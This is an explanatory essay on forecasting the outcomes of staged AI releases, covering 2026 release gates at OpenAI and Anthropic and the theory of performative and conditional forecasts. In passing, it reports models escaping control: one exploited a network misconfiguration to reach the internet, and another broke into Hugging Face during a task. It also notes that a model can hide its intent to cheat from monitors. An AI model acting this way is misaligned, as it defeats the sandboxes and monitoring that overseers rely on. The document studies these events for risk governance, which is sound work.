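# Forecasting the outcomes of staged AI deployment when the deployment decisions alter what is forecast

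## What staged deployment is and what is forecast about it

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to successively wider groups of people and deciding between stages whether to widen access further. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the strongest AI models, both worked this way in 2026. Each decision rests partly on forecasts of how often the model will do things nobody asked for, whether criminals will use it to break into computers, and how soon a competitor will have an equally strong model. The decision then changes the outcomes being forecast. If a company expects a wave of AI-assisted hacking and holds its model back for that reason, the wave may never come, and nobody can tell from its absence whether the forecast was any good.

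The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes between February and November 2019. OpenAI kept the largest until last because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse, and OpenAI released the full model after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

### Stages and gates

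Five stages cover most of what developers do. They differ in who can use the model and in how much the developer can later undo.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The developer's researchers, in sealed test environments | Nearly everything, as long as the seal holds |
| Internal use | Employees, for practical work | Employees' access, though not data that the model has already leaked |
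| Limited access | Selected outside users | Those users' access, though not what they have learned or built |
| General access | Anyone who signs up or pays | Everyone's access, at a cost to customers who depend on it; what attackers and rivals have learned stays with them |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nothing, since the copies stay in circulation |

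Developers' own schemes are coarser. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training it is least sure of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, and OpenAI has to rely more on its alignment. Much of the risk arises before external deployment. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same post, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

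A developer can withdraw access to a model more easily than it can undo what the model has already done. ITHome describes a "Control Room" with which OpenAI can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. A stop order ends what a model is doing, but the company no longer controls anything the model has already sent to an outside computer.

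A gate is the rule or judgement that decides whether a system moves to the next stage. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains part of the company's rule. Under it, OpenAI checks models against two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also wants such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so there is a gate on development as well.

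Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation about deployment. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

“Sufficiently” is open to interpretation, and companies interpret it differently. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted new safety practices because its coming model Astra looked potentially critical in cybersecurity. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release timelines. Anyone forecasting a release therefore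 has to forecast the judgement of the people who decide on it as well as the behaviour of the model.

### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 26 June 2026, and at the US government's request gave it first to a small group of partners. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites Bloomberg's figure of 20. President Trump had signed an executive order that month asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. Accounts differ on whether the government decided which customers got access. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would mean officials could refuse a customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing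 GPT-5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI planned general access within weeks and said it did not want such previews to become the long-term default.

GPT-6.1 Astra never got that far. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In the November post, OpenAI cites Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

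On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed several delays in one essay, and the press coverage conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two of them. Anthropic had “recently paused” the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay in the headline was to the training of Anthropic's *next* model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off that model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Scripps News gives the dates as November to January.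 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay under a headline about a release.

Confusing these delays matters for forecasting because they affect different outcomes. Pausing general release postpones both misuse by outsiders and revenue. Restricting internal use lowers the chance of an accident inside the company and slows the work employees would have done with the model. Starting training later delays everything that depends on the next model existing.

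Governments may come to control more of these gates. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei proposes in his essay that regulators should have the power to block commercial releases, and also internal training or deployment, where they judge the risk unacceptable. Forecasters would then also have to model the regulators' decisions and their reasons for them.

### What people forecast

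The quantities that matter at a gate fall into a handful of groups:

- How often the model itself misbehaves, for instance by going beyond what its user authorised. Part of the difficulty is measurement. OpenAI notes that a model which writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out, so a low observed rate can mean a well-behaved model or a poorly monitored one.
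- Misuse and accidents. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* the company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over AI. It draws on tests, outside experts, experience with other deployed models and monitoring after release.
- Adoption and economic effects, including the benefits that people lose while they wait. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview was that it kept the best tools from businesses and from the people who defend computer networks. Price matters here too: the company offered the mid-sized GPT-5.6 model at half the cost of GPT-5.5, with competitive performance.
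- Rivals' progress, which sets a limit on what holding back can achieve. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year.
- The capabilities of later models. The research nonprofit METR, which Anthropic let review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers put much of the speed-up down to help from AI itself, so decisions about internal use bear on this forecast as well.

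A deployment decision affects some of these more than others. Expanding access to a model from 20 partners to the whole public may change its misbehaviour per conversation only somewhat (the public asks for odder things), but it greatly increases the number of people who could misuse it. Rivals' progress depends partly on what they can learn from the release and partly on work they had already begun. It also depends on how cautious they are, which the forecaster may not know. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

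### Three effects that are easy to confuse

When people say that deployment decisions alter what is forecast, they can mean that a decision changes the outcome, that a decision changes how the world responds from then on, or that a forecast changes the decision. A hypothetical release illustrates the differences between these meanings.

A developer has given a new model to 20 partner firms and must decide whether to release it to everyone on 1 March. A forecaster wants to predict the number of serious break-ins during March in which attackers use the model. Suppose there would be 2 break-ins if the developer holds it back and 40 if it releases it. If *d* is the decision and *y* is the number of break-ins, then *y* = *f*(*d*), with *f*(hold) = 2 and *f*(release) = 40.

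The decision changes the outcome through ordinary causation, as a doctor's choice of dose does. The forecaster has to say which decision a number belongs to and find out what *f* looks like, which may be hard but is a familiar sort of problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is making a point about causation when he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so a single figure for it is incomplete without a stated policy. This view also suits Anthropic, which justifies its existence by the care it takes, but one can accept the point about forecasts without accepting that the company takes enough care.

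Now suppose the developer releases the model in March, counts 40 break-ins, withdraws it in April, and releases it again in May with the same safeguards. We have no particular reason to expect 40 break-ins again. Attackers have had a month to share ways to get past the safeguards, which raises the number, and software makers have had a month to patch the holes those attackers used, which lowers it. Because the March decision changed *f*, a forecast for May has to account for how *f* changes after each decision, which data from March alone can't show.

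In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. In response, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, cutting training off from the live internet and extending its monitoring. Any escape rate from before July was therefore measured on systems that OpenAI has since replaced.

So far nobody has acted on a forecast. Now suppose that in February the developer will release only if its forecasters expect fewer than 10 break-ins in March. The decision then depends on the forecast *p*, so *d* = *g*(*p*). If the forecasters predict 40, which is how many a release would lead to, the developer holds and March has 2 break-ins. Anyone who compares the forecast with the record will call it badly wrong. If they predict 5, the developer releases and March has 40. No single number can come true, because any forecast below 10 leads to 40 break-ins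 and any forecast of 10 or more leads to 2. The forecasters can still be right if they give one number for each decision, though March will test only one of them.

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it is about. The *response map* is the function from a forecast or a decision to what follows. It is *f* for decisions and *f*(*g*(*p*)) for forecasts that pass through the gate. If the forecasters had neither published their number nor let anyone use it, the release would still have caused break-ins and attackers would still have learned from it, but the forecast would not have been performative.

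OpenAI's handling of Astra in August was similar to the February case. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that internal evaluations showed the model might meet the Critical level for cyber capability, and that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on it until that work met stricter security controls. Because the estimate of danger led to the pause, later outcomes occurred under the new controls and provide little evidence of how accurate the estimate was under the old ones.

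### Why a trend assumes a policy

Fitting a line to two years of misuse reports and extending it through the next year assumes that developers will keep making release decisions as they did in those two years. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Governments were choosing policies by feeding them into statistical models that economists had fitted to past data. Lucas wrote such a model as *y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ), where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* the policy setting, *θ* the fitted coefficients and *ε* random shocks. He objected that *θ* summarises people's behaviour, which depends on the policy they expect. If *λ* is the rule by which the government sets *x*, then *θ* is a function of it, *θ*(*λ*), and data from the old rule do not reveal the coefficients under a new one. The usual example is that high inflation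 went with low unemployment in past data, but when governments tried to raise employment through steady inflation, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and the relation broke down. With AI releases, *λ* is the developer's policy for deciding whether to widen access. Attackers, customers and rival labs all plan around the access they expect, so a trend in their behaviour partly reflects the old release policy.

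That policy changed several times in 2026. The government had a part in the GPT-5.6 preview in June, OpenAI said in August that it wanted to revise its Preparedness Framework, and by November Anthropic had paused general releases and was about to try a 14-day wait before using new models in research on their successors. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases, so extrapolating from its earlier release dates will probably give dates that are too early. The critique gives no numbers for how far other trends shift. A pause in general releases immediately interrupts a trend in how many outsiders use the newest models, but it may hardly affect a trend in what models can do inside the lab, at least for a while.

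## Forecasts that change the decision they inform

In the February break-in case, no single forecast could come true because the developer always did the opposite of what the forecaster had assumed. Some economists once suspected that all public forecasts about people have this defect. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can be enough to make it false. Correcting for the public's reaction doesn't obviously help, because the public reacts to the corrected forecast too, and the forecaster has to correct again.

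### When a forecast can come true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts proved that a public forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still be correct. Let the response map *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes *p*. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that comes true once people have reacted to it, so *R*(*p*) = *p*. Such a value, which mathematicians call a fixed point, exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, and bounded, meaning that the outcome stays between two limits.

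The proof for a single quantity is short. If the outcome always lies between 0 and some maximum *M*, then *R*(0) is at least 0 and *R*(*M*) is at most *M*. So as the forecast *p* rises from 0 to *M*, the gap *R*(*p*) − *p* starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because the gap can't jump, it must equal zero for some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon used, extends the result to several quantities at once. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani later complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had started from the old regress and misunderstood their theorem.

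In a hypothetical example, a developer asks its forecasters how many serious incidents a model will cause next quarter, and grants less access the more incidents they forecast. If they forecast *p* incidents, it grants a share *a* = 1 − *p*/100 of full access, and 80*a* incidents follow. A forecast of 80 therefore leads to 20% access and 16 incidents, while a forecast of 16 leads to 84% access and 67.2 incidents. The forecast comes true only if *p* = 80(1 − *p*/100), which gives *p* ≈ 44.4 and access of about 55.6%.

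The forecasters could also have reached the self-consistent forecast of 44.4 by trial and error, each time publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. The response is *R*(*p*) = 80 − 0.8*p*, a line with slope −0.8, so each revision falls on the opposite side of 44.4 from the last and is 0.8 times as far from it. If full access would cause 120 incidents, the slope is −1.2. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at 54.5, but trial and error won't reach it because each revision is further away than the last.

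| Revision | 80 incidents at full access | 120 incidents at full access | 120 incidents, moving the forecast only halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 52 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 91.2 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 10.6 | 54.5 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 107.3 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 53.8 | 120 | 54.5 |

In the middle column, the forecasts end up swinging between 0 and 120 forever, because the developer can't grant less than no access or more than full access. The last column has a simple fix, in which the forecasters move only halfway from the old forecast to the latest outcome.

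If the forecasters know the response map, they can make these revisions on paper and solve the equation without any release. If they don't, each row of the table takes a real quarter, with real incidents, and in the first column the forecast is still almost 4 incidents off after ten quarters.

Critics of Simon's proof objected to its continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers, as incidents do. In the first version of the example, a forecast of 44 leads to 44.8 incidents, or 45 after rounding, and a forecast of 45 leads to 44. No whole-number forecast is exactly right, but an error of one incident is too small to matter. A more serious objection is that forecasters may not be able to make a correct forecast from the information they have. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction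 may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The incident forecast is self-negating because a higher number leads to fewer incidents. Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each kind. When a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may follow up and prevent it. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the forecast looks accurate even if treatment would have worked. A forecast about a rival AI developer could be self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose forecasters tell a company that its rival will probably launch a comparable model this quarter. The company hurries its own release, and the rival hurries in response.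 If the forecasters had called a launch unlikely, both companies might have waited. Each forecast would then have come true, so the company could not use self-consistency to choose between them.

### Gates with a threshold

Real gates often depend on a threshold, as OpenAI's does when a model reaches the High level. Suppose the developer releases only if the forecast is below 30 incidents, and there will be 80 incidents if it releases and 5 if it holds. The number of incidents, *R*(*p*), then jumps from 80 to 5 when the forecast *p* reaches 30, so the 1954 theorem doesn't apply. *R*(*p*) never equals *p*, so no single-number forecast comes true, as in February.

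The solution is also the same as in February. The pair "80 if you release, 5 if you hold" is well defined and doesn't change with the developer's decision, so the developer can apply its threshold to the first number and hold. Acting on such a pair doesn't invalidate it in real cases either, but real cases add a difficulty, because the reasons that lead a developer to release may also affect what happens afterwards.

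A developer could also remove the jump by widening access gradually, which can make a self-consistent forecast possible but not necessarily easy to find. Suppose it grants full access at a forecast of 20 incidents or less, none at 40 or more, and proportional amounts in between. The self-consistent forecast is then 32.6 incidents, with 37% access. But between 20 and 40, each additional incident forecast lowers the outcome by 3.75 incidents, so forecasters who kept publishing the last outcome as their next forecast would never settle on 32.6.

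### The theory of performative prediction

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a self-consistent forecast exists. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem because companies already retrain their predictive models whenever the data drift, and sometimes the models cause the drift. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked under what conditions this retraining converges and whether the resulting model is any good.

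Their subject is a prediction rule, such as the bank's credit-scoring formula, which turns facts about a case into a prediction. The symbol *θ* stands for the rule's parameters, the numbers that define it. In the incident example the rule is one number, so *θ* is just *p*. A data point *z* consists of the facts about a case and its outcome, and the loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) measures how badly the rule does on it, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *distribution map* *D*(*θ*) is the response map in this setting: it gives the whole distribution of data that arises once people use rule *θ*. The *performative risk* is the average loss of a rule on the data that the rule itself brings about:

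PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*).

A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would give the same rule back. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk, which is a rule's risk on the data it brings about itself. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes data from only one rule, while checking optimality also requires knowing how the world would respond to every other rule.

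Retraining means fitting a rule, using it, collecting the new data and fitting again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable rule if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The symbols are these:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the world to the rule. If two rules differ by a distance *δ*, their data differ by at most *εδ*. The measure of difference between data is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves.
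- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss: the minimum curvature with which the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. A large *γ* means that the data pick out one rule clearly.
- *β* is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. With a large *β*, a small shift in the data can move the best rule a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks towards zero when that factor is below 1. In the incident example with squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1. The sensitivity *ε* is the size of the slope, which is why revision converged at 0.8 and failed at 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In one of their cases, a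 simple version of the threshold gate, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

### What a stable forecast is worth

A forecast is stable if it equals the probability it produces, but even in a simple case a different forecast can have a lower expected error. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 + 0.2*q* when the forecast is *q*. The stable forecast is 75%, but a forecaster scored on squared error does better by forecasting 83%, even though the event then happens only 77% of the time. The expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the higher forecast moves the probability further from one half. This makes the event easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error in the forecast. (These numbers come from putting values into an example from Perdomo and colleagues.)

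Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, use a similar model to split the loss into the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the randomness left in the event. Minimising performative risk can mean accepting a larger gap in exchange for less randomness, so even a forecaster who knows exactly how the event responds to the forecast has a reason to give a biased number. This seems a good argument against rewarding a developer's forecasters purely for accuracy when their forecasts inform a release decision.

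Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute about whether forecasters should ever use this influence on purpose. On the appraisal view, a forecast's influence can be good, while on the mitigation view, forecasters should model the reaction and counteract it. Khosrowi, who drew the distinction, finds neither view satisfactory, because the first lets values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The dispute looks easier to avoid at a release gate than in medicine, because the forecasters can report what each decision would lead to and leave the choice to the people accountable for it.

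A stable rule can also be far worse than the best one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable rule has the highest performative risk of any. Every data point equals *εθ*, and the loss is −*βθz* + (*γ*/2)*θ*². Suppose *β* and *γ* are 1 and *ε* is 0.8. If the rule is *θ* = 0, the data are all 0 and the loss on those data is *θ*²/2, which is lowest at 0, so the rule is stable. From any other starting point, each retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.8, moving it towards 0. But the loss of a rule on its own data is −0.8*θ*² + 0.5*θ*² = −0.3*θ*², which is highest at 0, so repeated retraining converges to the worst rule available. In this problem that happens whenever *ε* lies between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, which is inside the range where retraining reliably converges.

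Miller and colleagues compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, where ideas sound right to people who already share them. They propose estimating the response map first, then choosing the rule that does best on that estimate. This requires more work from the forecaster than retraining does, because someone has to find out how the world responds to rules not yet in use.

Honest forecasts can also run into this problem, even though the loss in that construction isn't a forecasting error. In the incident example, the forecast of 44.4 comes true exactly, so no forecast can be more accurate. But the developer cares about incidents and access, and a true forecast may describe a bad combination of the two. With a stricter rule, *a* = 1 − *p*/50, the self-consistent forecast is 30.8 incidents at 38% access. Both forecasts come true under their own rules, so the developer has to choose between the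 rules on grounds other than accuracy. The stricter rule also makes the slope −1.6, so forecasters who learn only by revising would do worse under it.

### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo (2025) took up the case that the older theorems leave out, in which a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. He proved that a forecaster can always produce valid forecasts by randomising, however the forecasts influence outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within limits. "Valid" means calibrated, so that over all the occasions when the forecaster says about 30, the outcomes average about 30. He proved a stronger version, in which this also holds within subgroups of cases. The forecaster runs an algorithm for many rounds, which chooses each forecast to cancel its past errors, and then picks at random among the rules the algorithm used.

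The threshold gate illustrates what this achieves. Suppose the forecasters predict 29.9 incidents a third of the time and 30 the rest of the time. After a forecast of 29.9, the developer releases and has 80 incidents. After a forecast of 30, it holds and has 5. The average outcome is 30, in line with the average forecast. Yet nobody could plan with these forecasts, because they are always about 30 while the outcome is always 5 or 80. They explain none of the variation. Separating the 29.9s from the 30s would reveal the pattern, but Perdomo's guarantee for such cases covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

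Perdomo makes the same point with a yes-or-no event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly over 50% is calibrated but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in that problem. A flat forecast of 0% or 100% isn't calibrated, but it makes the outcome nearly certain and has an error of 0.01. So Morgenstern was wrong that performative events rule out valid forecasts, though validity in this sense is worth less than he might have supposed. At the threshold gate, the pair "80 if you release, 5 if you hold" is far more useful.

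### Measuring a forecast's influence

So far we have assumed that the response map is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, and past forecasts and outcomes alone are a poor guide because the same circumstances influence both. For example, dangerous models may get high incident forecasts and then have many incidents even if the forecasts had no effect on the outcomes.

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to each prediction before a live system uses it, then checking whether the system's next predictions move with the noise. The noise is unrelated to everything else, so if later predictions follow it, the earlier ones must have influenced them. When the influence is linear, an ordinary regression of the next prediction on the noise estimates its strength. Wager and colleagues tried the method on a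 classifier from a search engine, using about 100,000 historical data points, half of them for the test. They had added the feedback to the data themselves, so they could compare the method's estimate with the true feedback. The estimate matched the general shape of the feedback but not every detail.

The same regression would work with incidents as the outcome variable. Its standard error is roughly the ordinary variation in outcomes divided by the size of the random noise added to the forecasts and by the square root of the number of releases. Suppose incidents vary by 10 from quarter to quarter for unrelated reasons, and the forecasters shift their numbers randomly by about 5. With a margin of two standard errors, it then takes about 25 releases to distinguish a slope of −0.8 from 0, which would mean no influence, and about 400 to distinguish it from −1, the point where repeated revision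 stops converging.

Adding noise to a safety forecast would also be hard to defend to anyone harmed by the resulting release. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang looked for alternatives in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). They start by recording every prediction with the facts it was based on and the outcome that followed, which takes little effort. One can then fit a second model that takes both the facts and the prediction as inputs, and use it to estimate what would have happened under a different prediction.

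If a fixed formula makes the predictions, the same facts always come with the same prediction, and data alone can't separate their effects, however much there is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which the separation works. The first is some randomness in the predictions, as in the search-engine method. The second is a formula more complicated than the direct relation between facts and outcomes, so that its added complexity shows up in the outcomes only if the predictions had an effect. The third is a prediction that comes in steps, such as "high" and "low", while the facts affect outcomes smoothly. Cases just either side of a step are nearly alike except for the prediction, so a jump in outcomes there is evidence of the prediction's effect. The second and third conditions also require that the effects of the facts and the prediction add up without interacting.

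They tested this on census data with simulated effects of prediction. Under each condition, the model that took predictions as an input did about as well as one trained on data from the new situation. When none of the conditions held, including the predictions increased the errors.

A gate that turns a forecast into a yes or no creates the kind of step that the third condition requires. If a developer had hundreds of models with forecasts close to the threshold, it could compare those just above with those just below. For now it would have very few, so the comparison would be rough, and even that would require a record of each forecast from the day of the decision.

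### Where AI releases fit the theory badly

A company releases only a handful of leading models a year, while the bank in the credit example scores thousands of applicants and can retrain every month. This difference matters because Perdomo's error bound shrinks slowly as rounds accumulate. For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, one term of the bound is 4√(ln(1/*δ*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of rounds and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *δ* at 5%, that term alone takes about 4,800 rounds to fall to 0.1. After 20 rounds it is still above 1.5, which is too large to be informative about a number between 0 and 1. Actual errors could be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but a developer would have no assurance that they are.

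The decisions also do not repeat under the same conditions. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution of data. In the break-in example, by the second release in May, attackers had learned from the first and software makers had patched their holes. Some theoretical models do include memory, such as that of Tsoy and colleagues, in which the next period's outcome depends on the last outcome as well as on the forecast. They distinguish predictions that change more slowly than people adapt from predictions that change faster. That distinction seems important for AI releases, because attackers may not yet have adjusted when incidents are counted in the first week. But including memory means estimating more unknowns from the same few releases.

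The theory covers some strategic behaviour by the people who react. The distribution map can include loan applicants who rearrange their finances to meet the bank's criteria. The optimal rule is then what economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best move for a player who goes first and knows how the others will respond. Attackers who wait for a release and then look for weaknesses resemble these applicants. Rival developers differ because they also make forecasts and release decisions, often before the first company has moved, and may speed up merely because they expect that company to. Their response then depends on their beliefs about the company's future gates, and a map from the company's current forecast to the outcome omits those beliefs.

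Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that a prediction about one person has no effect on anyone else. A release violates this assumption almost immediately, because a forecast at a gate determines access for all users at once, and one user who finds a way past the safeguards can post it for the others.

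## Forecasts conditional on a deployment decision

Forecasting the outcome of each decision separately, as at the threshold gate, is ambiguous because "if the developer releases" can mean two things. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome given that we observe a particular decision. An *interventional forecast* is the probability of the outcome if someone imposed that decision, whatever the reasons for it. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(harm | release) and the interventional forecast as P(harm | do(release)).

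Take an invented developer. A new model is safe with probability 0.7, in which case releasing it carries a 2% chance of serious harm, or unsafe with probability 0.3, in which case the chance is 30%. The developer can't tell for certain which it has, but its tests are informative. It releases 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total | Chance of harm on release |
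|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the developer releases | 630 | 60 | 690 | 4.4% |
| Models the developer holds | 70 | 240 | 310 | 23.7% |
| All models | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 10.4% |

Someone who knows only that the developer has released a model should put the chance of harm at 4.4%. If a new owner ordered the release of the next model before anyone had tested it, the chance would be 10.4%. Both numbers are correct. An insurer covering whatever the developer chooses to release needs the 4.4% figure. If a board that accepts risks of up to 5% relies on that figure to release every model without screening, the chance of harm will be 10.4%, because the 4.4% applies only to models released after screening.

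The gap can make a useful precaution look harmful. Suppose the developer releases all 1,000 models, including the 310 it would otherwise have held, and gives those 310 a safeguard that halves their chance of causing harm. Models with the safeguard then cause harm 11.8% of the time, and models without it 4.4%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but removing the safeguard because of them would double the chance of harm from the 310 models.

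In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin retell the case of an algorithm, based on a Pittsburgh study, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk. Similarly, an AI model with dangerous knowledge of biology could have a clean record because it had always been deployed with safeguards.

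Zezulka and Genin also favour a separate forecast for each option, because people who disagree about what matters can then argue from the same numbers. At a release gate, that would let a security team and a sales team use the same forecasts. The options must be defined carefully, though, since "hold" might mean a month's delay or another year with 20 partner firms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point that public agencies should compare a predictive system with what they would do without it, since they would usually still do something.

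### Putting the gate's evidence into the question

The most direct fix is to tell the forecasters what the developer knows. Suppose the developer bases its decision on a single test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass, and releases every model that passes. The question "How likely is harm if the developer releases a model that has passed?" then has the same answer, 4.4%, on either reading. For a model that has failed, the answer is 23.7%. The two kinds of forecast agree once the question includes everything that influences both the decision and the outcome.

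This requires the developer to give up some secrecy. Test results can reveal trade secrets, and details of tests for weapons knowledge may themselves be dangerous. A question also can't list every consideration in advance. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and if it tends to do so after an engineer mentions something odd, the decision still reflects information that the forecasters lack. The developer also never releases a model that has failed, so forecasters can never check the 23.7% figure against an outcome.

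Publishing the gate without the results is easier but helps forecasters less. If they know that the developer stops 80% of unsafe models, they can at least see how much the 4.4% figure depends on that screening.

### Decision markets and the timing of forecasts

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to compare their options. In such a *decision market*, traders bet on an outcome under each option, and the organiser refunds all bets on the options that are not chosen. If a contract that pays $1 if harm follows release trades at 4 cents, traders put the probability of harm, given release, at about 4%. Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*.

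Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem with conditional prices. In *Decision Selection Bias* he illustrates it with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. The traders know only roughly what the shares would be worth either way, while the board knows exactly and acts on it. In his example, the market's prices favour keeping the chief executive even though the traders' own information favours dismissal. He says he designed this as a worst case, and that most of the other cases he tried showed little distortion.

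In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem is general and that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove it. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had made much the same case. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and the other market is cancelled. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If others find out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund, so the trader mostly ends up paying for B when it always lands heads.

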